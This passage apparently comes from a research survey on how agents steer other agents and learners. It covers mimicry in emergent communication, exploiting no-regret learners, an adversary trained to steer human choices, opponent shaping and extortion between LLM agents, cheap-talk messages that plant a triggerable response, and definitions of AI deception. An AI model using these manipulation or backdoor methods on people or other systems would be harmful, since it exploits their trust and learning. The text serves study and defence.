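For example, suppose there are four equally likely states, and half of the signals come from an outside source that is always right. A signal for the first state then raises its probability from 0.25 to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$, and lowers each of the others to 0.125. If only a correct guess matters, the listener should act as if the signal were true. This would still be the best response if only one signal in ten came from outside, which would raise the probability of the first state to just 0.325.

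Once the listener has learned this, the speaker can induce the action that is best for both by imitating the outside signal for the true state.

When outside signals are too common, the speaker's own messages have little effect on the listener, so it is hard to learn which ones work. Cope and McBurney suggest that an outside source might help most if it disappears over time, but they did not test this.

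### How good the first messages have to be

Agents may fail to learn to communicate even when one process trains them both. Cope and McBurney show this with a game in which the speaker can either send a message or do other work worth $u$ to the team. The listener guesses which of $|Z|$ equally likely states the speaker has observed, and a correct guess is worth 1.

If the speaker always works, the listener guesses correctly once in $|Z|$ attempts, so the team expects to earn

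$$\alpha = u + \frac{1}{|Z|}.$$

Perfect communication earns 1, so it is the best strategy whenever $\alpha < 1$. But a team has to get there from its present strategy. Suppose a mutation makes the speaker send a message with probability $q$, and the listener guesses correctly with probability $p$ when it does. The new team earns

$$(1-q)\,\alpha + q\,p.$$

This exceeds $\alpha$ only if $p > \alpha$. The condition doesn't depend on $q$, so sending messages less often doesn't lower the threshold.

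With $u = 0.3$ and four states, $\alpha = 0.55$. The listener is right 25% of the time by chance, but selection favours communication only if it makes the listener right more than 55% of the time, because the gain from better guessing has to exceed the value of the work the speaker gives up. A pair that always communicates and reaches 40% earns 0.40 instead of 0.55, so an optimiser that keeps only the better team will reject it. A team whose speaker already spends all its time sending useless messages earns only 0.25, so any improvement in the listener's guessing is enough.

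Cope and McBurney then estimate how likely evolution is to cross the gap. Let $\mu$ be the probability of a mutation that moves at least $\alpha$ of the probability in one of an agent's choices to another action. If the listener already responds differently to each message, only the speaker has to change, and the probability of the right mutation is $\mu/|A_s|$, where $|A_s|$ is the number of actions the speaker can take. If the listener responds at random, both agents have to change at once in matching ways, and the probability is less than $\mu^2/(|A_s||A_l|)$, where $|A_l|$ is the number of actions the listener can take.

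Suppose $\mu$ is 1%, the speaker has five actions, and the listener has four. The right change then has a probability of 1 in 500 with a competent listener and less than 1 in 200,000 with a random one. Outside signals make the listener competent. While the speaker is silent, they are the only signals, so the listener can learn the correct responses without interference.

The calculation may exaggerate how hard it is for communication to begin without outside signals. When the speaker never sends messages, the listener's responses to them don't affect the team's reward, so mutations in those responses can accumulate by chance, much as hidden preferences did in Krakauer and Johnstone's simulations. A listener could acquire a useful response long before any speaker triggers it, so the two mutations need not coincide. Outside signals would still speed this up, because selection would then favor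 correct responses.

### Testing mimicry in a simulated world

Cope and McBurney tested these ideas with two agents on a grid. Both have to stand on a resource at the same time to collect it. They have 50 steps, earning 10 points for each resource and losing 0.1 for each step in which they don't collect one. At each step, an agent can move, stay still or send a signal, which its partner hears if nearby. Resources sometimes emit signals too. A listener can tell roughly where a signal came from, but not whether its partner or a resource emitted it.

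An agent that has found a resource can call its partner over by imitating the resource's signal. To measure the effect, the researchers varied how many of the resources' signals the agents could produce.

Cope and McBurney first evolved populations of 256 on a five-by-five grid. Three of ten runs converged when the agents could imitate the resource, and three of ten when they could not. They report that mimicry had a significant effect, but they compare only the six successful runs. Three runs per condition is very little evidence, and because runs failed equally often in both conditions, there is no sign that mimicry made communication more likely to emerge.

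They then used reinforcement learning on a ten-by-ten grid, where resources had five different signals. All ten runs in each condition succeeded. The table gives the results after 5 million training steps.

| Resource signals the agents could imitate | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8.51 | 0.91 |
| One | 11.90 | 1.26 |
| None | 9.84 | 7.92 |

These rewards correspond to roughly 1.3, 1.7 and 1.5 resources per game. Agents that could imitate one signal did clearly better than agents that could imitate all five, but their advantage over agents that could imitate none is much less certain. If the standard deviations describe variation between the ten runs, that advantage of about 2 points has a standard error of about 2.5. There is stronger evidence that runs with mimicry were far more consistent than runs without it.

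Reward began to rise earliest for agents that could imitate all five signals, but by the end they did worse on average than agents that could imitate none. Agents that could imitate one signal began to use it much more often at about the time their reward rose, and less often once their reward levelled off. Cope and McBurney conclude that imitation helps communication begin but later gets in the way, because the best strategies require the listener to know where a signal came from. The timing fits this explanation, but agents that are learning quickly change many behaviours at once. Replacing the shared signal with a private one partway through training would test the explanation directly.

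Sea lampreys have something similar to the one-signal condition. The male pheromone and larval odour share an attractive compound, but their other contents differ enough for spawning females to tell the two apart.

### Leading a teammate on purpose

An agent can also plan to lead a teammate whose rule it knows. Research on *ad hoc teamwork* studies how an agent should cooperate with partners it did not train with and can't reprogram. In *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2010) consider a partner that always plays the best response to what the leader did before. Because this rule is fixed, the leader faces the kind of one-agent problem described in the first section, with its own last action as part of the state.

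For example, suppose two agents each choose A, B or C in every round and both receive the payoff in this table.

| | Teammate plays A | Teammate plays B | Teammate plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Leader plays B | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Leader plays C | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The leader and its teammate have both been playing A. If the leader keeps playing A, they earn 15 over the next three rounds. If it switches straight to C, they earn nothing in the first round, because the teammate is still playing A, and then 10 in each of the next two, for a total of 20. If it switches to B first and then to C, they earn 4, 7 and 10, for a total of 21. After either switch, both agents earn 10 per round from then on. A leader that considered only the next round would never leave A, just as a speaker that can't accept an early loss never begins to communicate.

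Genter and Stone (2014) apply the same approach to a larger group in *Influencing a Flock via Ad Hoc Teamwork*. Simulated birds turn towards the average heading of their neighbours, and the researchers control a few leaders that steer the flock in a desired direction. A leader may have to turn further than it wants the others to turn. If a bird averages the headings of three neighbours flying at 0 degrees and one leader, the leader has to fly at about 40 degrees to turn it by 10. This method could guide birds away from an airport, which would also benefit the birds, but it would work equally well for guiding them into a net.

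The methods for finding adversarial inputs can also be useful to the target. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2021), in *Unadversarial Examples*, design patterns that make objects easier for a trained vision system to recognise. In the notation of the second section, they look for a pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\log \pi_2(a^* \mid o \text{ with } \delta \text{ on the object})\big],$$

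where $a^*$ is the object's correct label. This is nearly the objective that Hussenot and colleagues used for their masks, except that the chosen output is now the right one. The designer also has an easier task than an attacker, because the pattern can be large and visible. It goes on the object itself, so nobody has to tamper with the camera feed.

### The same signal with different payoffs

If one rule in Cope and McBurney's grid changed so that a single agent could collect a resource and keep the points, an agent that had spotted a resource could draw its rival away by imitating a resource from an empty corner. Only the payoffs would have changed, as with the lean that served both the intruder and the colleague in the first section.

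Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, classifies signals by their effects on the fitness of the signaller, $P_S$, and the receiver, $P_R$. If $P_S$ and $P_R$ include every cost, reliable communication evolves only when both are positive, because otherwise at least one side evolves not to take part. Outcomes may be more mixed among agents that learn. Catteeuw and Manderick, in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, found that honest and dishonest signalling could coexist among selfish learners.

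A receiver with a fixed policy can't stop responding to the signal, so whether it gains depends on how far its interests overlap with the steering agent's. This is true whether the steering agent found the signal through a gradient, trial and error, imitation or natural selection.

How far two animals' interests overlap can also depend on the response. A male and female splitfin may both gain when she uses his tail band to choose a mate, but only he gains when she mistakes it for food. Females lost the feeding response but still use the band to choose mates.

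## What changes when the other agent learns, as people do?

Female splitfins took generations to stop mistaking a male's tail band for food. An agent that learns can drop a harmful response much sooner, sometimes after a few bad experiences. The one-agent problem from the first section then no longer applies, because the target's policy $\pi_2$ keeps changing. But the target's learning rule usually stays the same, and a steering agent can exploit that instead.

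Let $h_t$ be everything the target retains from its past, such as the weights of its network or its running estimates of what each action earns. A learning agent then consists of two functions, one that picks actions and one that updates $h$:

$$a_{2,t} \sim \pi_2(\,\cdot \mid o_t, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = U(h_t, o_t, a_{2,t}, r_{2,t}).$$

The contents of $h$ change at every step, but $\pi_2$ and $U$ do not, so together they form a fixed map from histories to action probabilities. If the steering agent treats $h$ as part of the state, as it did for the guard who remembered the last five leans, it faces a one-agent problem again. Its actions now also affect what the target will do much later, so it may do better overall by giving something up early. For example, the intruder could run the way it leans whenever there is nothing worth stealing, so that the guard keeps trusting leans.

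### How many false calls a learner will answer

Suppose one animal calls when it has found food, and another decides whether to answer. Answering pays 1 if the food is there and costs 0.5 if it is not, while ignoring the call pays nothing. If a share $f$ of the calls are false, answering earns an average of

$$(1-f)\cdot 1 - f \cdot 0.5 = 1 - 1.5f.$$

This is positive when $f$ is below two thirds, so a listener that learns should stop answering once more than two thirds of the calls are false. A fixed listener keeps answering, and loses 0.5 each time if every call is false.

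Suppose also that the caller gains 1 whenever the listener answers a false call, because it can then eat undisturbed, and gains nothing from a true call. Over 900 calls, it can gain 900 from a fixed listener but only about 600 from a learner, because the other 300 calls have to be true. The learner then earns 300 from the true calls and loses 300 on the false ones, so it does no better than if it had ignored every call. The caller can't push the learner's total far below zero.

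This is the obedience constraint that limited the job recommender in the section on messages. The classic theory assumes that the sender announces its signalling policy in advance and sticks to it. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) shows that a sender can always do almost as well against a receiver that learns as it could in that setting. In models like that of *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024), the receiver chooses its responses from past experience alone, so the sender doesn't have to announce anything.

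How fast the listener stops depends on its learning rule. A simple rule keeps an estimate $Q$ of what answering earns and moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new result $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting estimate of 1, the listener answers 11 false calls in a row before its estimate falls below zero. A listener that averages over its whole past reacts more slowly the longer the caller has been honest. After 100 true calls, it answers about 200 false ones in a row.

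A listener that has stopped responding to calls no longer learns whether they are true. Unless it still responds occasionally, it will miss the food if the caller becomes honest again.

The limit applies to the combined calls of all the animals that the listener can't tell apart. If ten animals sound alike and call equally often, six of them can lie every time as long as the other four are honest. A listener that learns to recognise voices can hold each caller to the limit separately.

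### Exploiting the order of events

The food-call limit holds for any *no-regret* listener. A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. A no-regret learner keeps its regret small compared with the number of rounds. Ignoring every call earns zero, so a no-regret listener can't average much less than zero, and can't answer many more than two false calls for each true one.

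Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, a steering agent can get arbitrarily close to its *Stackelberg value* against any no-regret learner. The Stackelberg value is what the steering agent would earn if it publicly committed to its best policy and the target then played a best response. In the food-call game, this is two thirds per call. They also prove that the steering agent can't get more than this value in the long run if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions, such as answering and ignoring.

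With three actions, it sometimes can. Each cell of this table gives the steering agent's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering agent plays Top | 0 / 0.1 | −1 / −1 | −2 / 0 |
| Steering agent plays Bottom | 0 / −1 | −2 / 1 | 2 / 0 |

The steering agent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it committed to Bottom, the learner would play Middle. To make Right a best response, the steering agent would have to play Top at least half the time, and then it would earn nothing on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

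Now suppose that the learner nearly always plays the action that would have earned the most in total so far. Deng and colleagues call such learners *mean-based*, and several widely used no-regret algorithms belong to this group. The steering agent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500:

1. After 500 rounds of Top, the totals are 50 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Middle. The learner has been playing Left.
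2. When the steering agent switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round. The learner keeps playing it for about 50 rounds, until its total has fallen to 0.
3. Right now has the highest total. Middle gains 1 per round but starts from −450, so it catches up only at the end. The learner plays Right for 450 rounds, and the steering agent earns 900.

The learner would have earned 450 in those last rounds by playing Middle, but it was still counting the losses Middle would have made in the first half. It finished with a total of 0 and had no regret, because no single action would have earned more over the whole game.

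*Mean-based algorithms* (2026) argues from this kind of case that mean-based learners are more "predictable" than exploitable. Whether the learner was exploited depends on the baseline. It lost nothing compared with always playing Right, but it lost 450 compared with a learner that noticed the switch. A stricter standard, *swap regret*, captures this loss by measuring how much better the learner would have done if it had replaced one action with another every time it played the first. Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with no swap regret limits the steering agent to its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends the analysis to games where players have private information.

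The best sequence is easy to find in this small game. According to *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025), no efficient algorithm can find the best sequence for every game, even when the steering agent knows the other agent's learning algorithm. A steering agent can instead look for a good sequence by trial and error.

### An adversary trained against people

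The rule by which a person learns is unknown, but researchers can estimate one from data. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They then trained a recurrent neural network, a network with memory, to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices, the rewards they had received, and what was on the screen. This network served as a surrogate model of a human learner.

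The researchers froze the surrogate and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it, because training against real people would have taken far too many trials. They then tested the adversary on new participants recruited online. In two of the three tasks, the surrogate ran alongside each participant and updated its memory with their real choices. The adversary could use this memory as an estimate of $h_t$.

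In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether each choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It tried to make people choose one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. It trained on a surrogate of 484 people. The 157 people who then faced it chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from two squares with equal rewards.

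The adversary managed this by controlling which rewards people saw. In simulations, it began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, it put rewards on the other square, where they went unseen. The researchers call this "burning" rewards. It rewarded the target only now and then, to save rewards for later, but briefly did so more often if the person strayed. One simulated person tended to try the other square, get nothing, and go straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after each attempt.

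The 70% figure shows that the adversary could steer people's choices, but not that they lost money. Someone who always picked the same square would have collected exactly 25 rewards, and someone who tossed a coin would have collected 25 on average, whatever the adversary did. Tossing a coin would also have prevented the steering, as it did for the guard.

Each adversary worked better against the kind of learner it was trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues repeated the procedure with 1,000 simulated Q-learners, which update their estimates by a rule like the listener's above. Without being told the rule, the new adversary got them to choose the target square 73.4% of the time. It used different tactics, such as saving most of the other square's rewards until near the end. When the researchers swapped the adversaries, the one trained on human data reached only 55.2% against Q-learners, and the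 one trained on Q-learners reached 58.1% against the human surrogate.

The second task had no rewards to manipulate. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common "go" shape, but not for the "no-go" shape that made up a tenth of the trials. The adversary chose only the order of the shapes and could not see the participant's responses. Even with this limited control, it caused a modest increase in errors. The 139 people who faced its order made an average of 11.7 errors, about 23% more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random. People wrongly press the bar more often as the task goes on, so the adversary placed more of the no-go shapes towards the end. It still spread them out, since a cluster would probably have made people more careful.

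The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could send some of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the trustee could return any part of it. The surrogate learned from 232 people whose trustee had made random repayments. Dezfouli and colleagues then trained two adversaries to play the trustee, one to maximise its own earnings and the other to minimise the gap between the two players' total earnings.

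The selfish adversary repaid generously at first to gain trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fair adversary. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, ended with a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the others. It also repaid generously early on, to encourage larger investments. If a participant sends fewer than 5 units, they keep more than 15 and the trustee receives less than 15, so no repayment can make the two equal. Larger investments also leave more for both players, because each unit sent adds two to their combined earnings.

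The same surrogate and training method therefore produced a selfish steering agent or a cooperative one, depending only on the adversary's reward.

The online tasks were short and paid about a cent per reward, and each participant met the adversary only once. The results don't show whether people would catch on over weeks or with more money at stake. The surrogate may also be unreliable in the unusual situations an adversary creates, because it learned from people in ordinary ones. In the first task, it chose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real participants. The researchers suggest that the people it learned from may have differed from those who faced the adversary.

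### Did the adversary change how people learn?

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues reanalysed the two-square task and the go/no-go task with much simpler networks, which had only four internal units and so were easier to examine. If we repeatedly feed such a network the same event, such as choosing a particular square and getting nothing, its preference settles at a stable value, or *fixed point*.

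For that event, the fixed point was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under the adversary's. These are logits, like the score $z$ in the section on edited inputs, and correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%. The natural reading is that repeated disappointment turned people slightly away from a square under ordinary rewards, but they kept choosing it under the adversary's. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of people's decisions rather than manipulating them one trial at a time.

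If so, people's learning rule is less fixed than the surrogate method assumes. But the way people learn may not have changed. The adversary often withheld rewards from the target just when people were most committed to it, so a small network fitted to those choices could learn that people repeat a choice after it goes unrewarded. Testing whether a single, larger network could predict choices under both reward schedules would help distinguish these explanations. Dezfouli and colleagues' surrogate was fitted only to choices made without the adversary, yet the adversary trained on it still worked on real people, so at least part of the learning rule must have stayed the same.

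George and colleagues also found that the fixed points at baseline predicted how susceptible a person would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of people who resisted were close to indifferent at baseline, like the coin-tossing guard. They propose auditing online services by fitting such a network to each user's behaviour and looking for fixed points outside the normal range. This audit might also flag an unusual reward schedule that has an innocent purpose.

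### Building the other agent's learning into one's own

*Opponent shaping* means acting so as to influence how another agent's policy changes as it learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA, in which the steering agent calculates this influence directly. (The "opponent" can also be a partner.)

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the agents' expected total rewards. An ordinary or *naive* learner changes its own parameters in whatever direction raises its own reward, as if the other agent were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a naive learning step, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, and tries to raise its own reward *after* that step. To a first approximation, this reward is

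$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^T\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

The learning rule that follows has one extra term:

$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)^T\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2,$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The mixed derivative on the right measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. The factor before it measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy.

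For example, suppose that doing a favour costs 1 and is worth 3 to the other agent. Agent 2 does a favour with probability $y$, and agent 1 returns each favour with probability $x$. Then

$$V_1 = 3y - xy, \qquad V_2 = 3xy - y.$$

Returning favours lowers agent 1's immediate payoff, so its ordinary gradient is $-y$, and a naive agent 1 learns to return fewer of them. Agent 2's gradient is $3x - 1$, so it learns to do more favours only if agent 1 returns more than a third of them. LOLA adds the term $\eta \cdot (3-x) \cdot 3$ to agent 1's gradient. With $x = y = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this term is 0.84, which outweighs the $-0.2$ from the ordinary gradient, so agent 1 learns to return more favours.

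This threshold of one third is the same as the limit in the food-call example. When agent 1 returns a share $x$ of the favours, agent 2 earns $3x - 1$ per favour, twice what the listener earns per answered call when a share $x$ of the calls are true. If agent 1 were a steering agent that planned far ahead, it could return just over a third of the favours. Agent 2 would learn to do a favour every time, and agent 1 would earn about 2.67 per round while agent 2 earned almost nothing. If agent 1 returned every favour, each would earn 2. Game theorists call it *extortion* when a player makes cooperation worthwhile for the other but keeps most of the benefit.

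Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. The best-known cooperative policy is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners almost always ended up defecting against each other and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81% of their policies were consistent with tit-for-tat.

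When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54. Two naive learners earned −1.99 each in that experiment, so shaping benefited both agents, though the LOLA agent gained more. An agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA gained nothing by doing so. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, whereas two LOLA agents playing each other earned −1.04 each.

LOLA assumes access to the other agent's parameters and learning rule, and it looks only one learning step ahead. Foerster and colleagues tested it with and without access to the parameters in a game where each agent earned a point for taking any coin but lost two points whenever the other agent took a coin of its colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, this fell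 to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from indiscriminate collecting.

A later method, Advantage Alignment, avoids the mixed derivative. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies it to investment decisions that involve many agents. An action's *advantage*, $A$, is how much better it is than the agent's average in that state. Agent $i$ replaces its own advantage with

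$$A_i^* = A_{i,t} + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_{i,k}\Big) A_{j,t},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The inner sum records how well things have gone for agent $i$ so far. Suppose that $\beta\gamma = 0.5$ and that an action costs agent $i$ 1 but gives the other agent 3. If the inner sum is 2, the action scores $-1 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 3 = 2$, so agent $i$ learns to take it. If the sum is −2, the action scores −4. The agent therefore learns to help others when things have gone well for it and to withhold help when they have gone badly, much like tit-for-tat.

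### Extortion between trained agents

A steering agent can also learn to shape without any formula for the other's learning, if its training reward covers a long enough period. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed this with two copies of a small language model that learned to play repeated games. One copy, the learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, with a reward that covered all of them, so it was rewarded for moves that changed the learner to its advantage. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes.

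In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 each per round. A shaper earned 3.96 per round while the learner it played against earned 0.10, with the learner cooperating almost every time and the shaper almost never. The researchers repeated this with learners that varied in how inclined they were to cooperate at the start, and the shaper averaged 3.97.

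These learners did far worse than the food-call limit allows. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting would have guaranteed them at least 1 per round. In matching pennies, they lost 0.99 per round, although choosing by coin toss would have lost nothing on average. The limit applies only to learners with no regret, which PPO, the algorithm used to train these learners, doesn't guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, they probably did badly because a policy that almost never defects gets almost no evidence that defecting would earn more. The shaper's behaviour during training fits this explanation. It cut its cooperation sharply at first, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

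The same method helped both sides in a stag hunt, where each player can catch a hare alone but catching a more valuable stag takes both players. Ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and earned an average of 1.30. With a shaper, both players earned 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma where the shaper got an extra reward for mutual cooperation, the learner earned 2.86, compared with 1 when neither agent was a shaper. All of these results come from one small model playing two-action games in which the players could not talk to each other.

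Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied agents that adapt without changing their weights. They trained a network with memory to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly chosen fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best response. The researchers then froze its weights, so that it still adapted within each game but always by the same learning rule. A new agent trained against it learned to extort it.

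Weis and colleagues then trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Each tried to push the other into cooperating, and both became more cooperative. The same happened when they trained agents from the start on a mixture, with half the games against random fixed strategies and half against another learner. When the fixed strategies were removed, or the agents were told whom they were facing, both agents ended up defecting. They had no need to adapt within a game, so they could not be extorted, and neither could push the other towards cooperation.

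### Messages that plant a response

A listener learns to ignore false food calls because it loses something by responding to them. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) studies messages that a learner has no particular reason to ignore until its training is over. At each step, the victim sees the true state $s$ and a cheap-talk message $f(s)$ from the adversary. The adversary can't hide any of the state, see the victim's actions or weights, or change $f$ while the victim is training.

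Such an adversary cannot influence a victim that keeps a separate table entry for every combination of state and message, provided that all the entries for a state start out the same. Each state always comes with the same message, so the message adds no information. But a neural network uses the same weights for many states, so a message in one state can affect what the network learns about another.

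Lu and colleagues searched for useful messages by training new victims from scratch with many slightly different versions of $f$, then moving $f$ towards the versions that worked best. In CartPole, this took about 8.4 million victims, which they could train in two hours on four graphics processors. The resulting messages made victims learn much less than they did with random or blank messages. What victims learned from the early part of an episode interfered with what they learned from the later part. Messages chosen to help victims sped up their learning.

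The researchers then tried to plant a response during training that could be triggered later. In one task, the victim learned to move a robot arm to a blue circle. One set of messages accompanied its training, and a second set was meant to send the arm afterwards to a yellow circle that the adversary had chosen. The researchers optimised both sets together. The arm reached the yellow circle almost as reliably as under a policy trained directly to go there, although the adversary had never trained on that particular victim.

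The training messages were essential in this task. When Lu and colleagues used random messages during training, even an adversary that could practise on the finished victim did not achieve full control. In a separate test with a pendulum, the planted messages gave each of ten victims a wide range of responses, and these were nearly the same across victims. This explains how the adversary could control a victim it had never encountered.

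For comparison, the researchers tried an adversary that kept adjusting its messages while the victim was learning. It had more freedom but did less damage, because it didn't plan for how the victim would change, and the victim learned to ignore it. The more successful adversary had to train huge numbers of victims with the same algorithm in the same simple environment. That would be much harder for someone trying to control a self-driving car through a billboard, one of the settings the paper discusses.

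### Teaching through a partner's behaviour

A partner can also get the learner to adopt a particular policy without misleading it. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example. A partner plays $a$ or $b$, and the learner earns 1 for matching it, $r$ for doing nothing and 0 for a mismatch. The partner normally plays $a$, so the learner should too. An attacker who controls the partner during training wants the learner to do nothing instead.

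If the partner plays $a$ with probability $p$, the better of the two guesses earns the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is at least 0.5. The attacker can therefore succeed only if $r$ is above 0.5, and only by making the partner unpredictable. With $r = 0.7$, the partner could play $a$ 60% of the time, and doing nothing would beat the best guess by 0.1. With $r = 0.4$, the attacker fails whatever the partner does. An attacker who could edit the learner's rewards could avoid this limit by raising $r$ above 1.

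In larger environments, it can be hard even to tell whether such an attack is possible. The paper proves that deciding this is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

The learner makes no mistake during training, because doing nothing is the best response to the partner it has. But once the partner goes back to playing $a$ every time, the learner earns only 0.7 per round (with $r = 0.7$) when it could earn 1. If it is still learning and sometimes tries $a$, it will discover this, but if its developers have frozen its policy, it will keep losing 0.3 per round.

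## Does inducing an action count as deception?

The learner in the last example adopted the policy its attacker wanted, but what it had learned about its partner was true at the time. Whether the attacker deceived the learner depends on how we define deception, which researchers don't agree on. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of the word.

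Some definitions ask only whether the sender of a signal gains from the receiver's mistake. Others also require the receiver to form a false belief, and the strictest require the sender to intend this. We can compare them on three cases:

- A robot lies on the ground, and its opponent falls over at the sight of it.
- An animal gives a food call where there is no food, then eats undisturbed elsewhere while the listener goes to look.
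- A company runs ten trials of a product, of which four succeed, and truthfully reports those four.

| What the definition requires | Falling robot | False food call | Selective report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender gains from the receiver's mistake | Only on a loose reading | Yes | Yes, if the reader is misled |
| The receiver forms a false belief | No | Yes | Yes, if the reader is misled |
| The sender intends the false belief | No | Depends on why the animal calls | Depends on why the company left out the failures |

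### Judging by the effect

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025) adapts a functional definition of deception from research on animal signals. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive, regardless of the sender's intent, if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the sender, the response is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's own.

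The best argument for this approach is that researchers can apply it without knowing what goes on inside the sender. An orchid that imitates a female insect has no plans, but it exploits male insects as effectively as if it did. People who act on a misleading signal also suffer the same harm whether or not anyone meant to mislead them.

The false food call clearly fits the definition of deception. The robot's opponent also makes a mistake that benefits the robot, but falling over is not a reasonable response to any belief about a robot on the floor, so the robot's trick is more like shining a bright light in someone's eyes than deceiving them.

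Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to judging deception by its results alone. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a system trades on inside information, and another decides whether it admits this. A quarter of the time, the system trades and doesn't admit it. The result looks like deception, but the second toss doesn't depend on whether the system traded.

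Chen and colleagues' definition can handle this case because they also look for signs that a false signal is part of a strategy. The signal should become more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, recur in similar situations, and change what the receiver does. The coins fail the first test, which an animal would pass if it gave more false calls when it had more food to protect.

### Requiring a false belief

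A steering agent can affect its target's action by many routes. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, focus on the route through the target's beliefs, $b_2$. They break the effect into three steps:

$$\frac{\partial P(a_2)}{\partial \pi_1} = \frac{\partial P(a_2)}{\partial \pi_2}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi_2}{\partial b_2}\cdot\frac{\partial b_2}{\partial \pi_1}.$$

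The steering agent's policy changes what the target believes, the belief changes the target's policy, and the target's new policy changes its action.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a system, such as a program, as having a belief to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour. Supposing that the listener believes there is food helps us predict that it will walk towards a food call, but no belief about a robot on the floor would help us predict that its opponent will fall over.

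This distinction affects which remedy works. We can correct a false belief with better information, for example by letting the listener see that there is no food. But the falling robot's opponent already had an accurate view of the robot, and it did better when researchers hid the robot from it. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent did cause something like false beliefs, since its messages distorted its teammates' internal estimates of which cells the team had covered.

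The selective report contains no false statement, so whether it creates a false belief depends on the reader. Someone who assumes the company ran only four trials will conclude that the product always works, while someone who knows the company never publishes failures will not. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts true but misleading statements as deception, along with deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion.

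The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) also raises the question of whether deception must aim to create false beliefs or can consist in preventing true ones. The question matters for agents that learn. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews methods that let agents give each other rewards to encourage cooperation. In the apple-picking game Harvest, an agent with unlimited rewards to give could reward the others for not exploring and keep most of the apples for itself. The rewards are real, so the others need not believe anything false, but they never discover what they could have gained by exploring.

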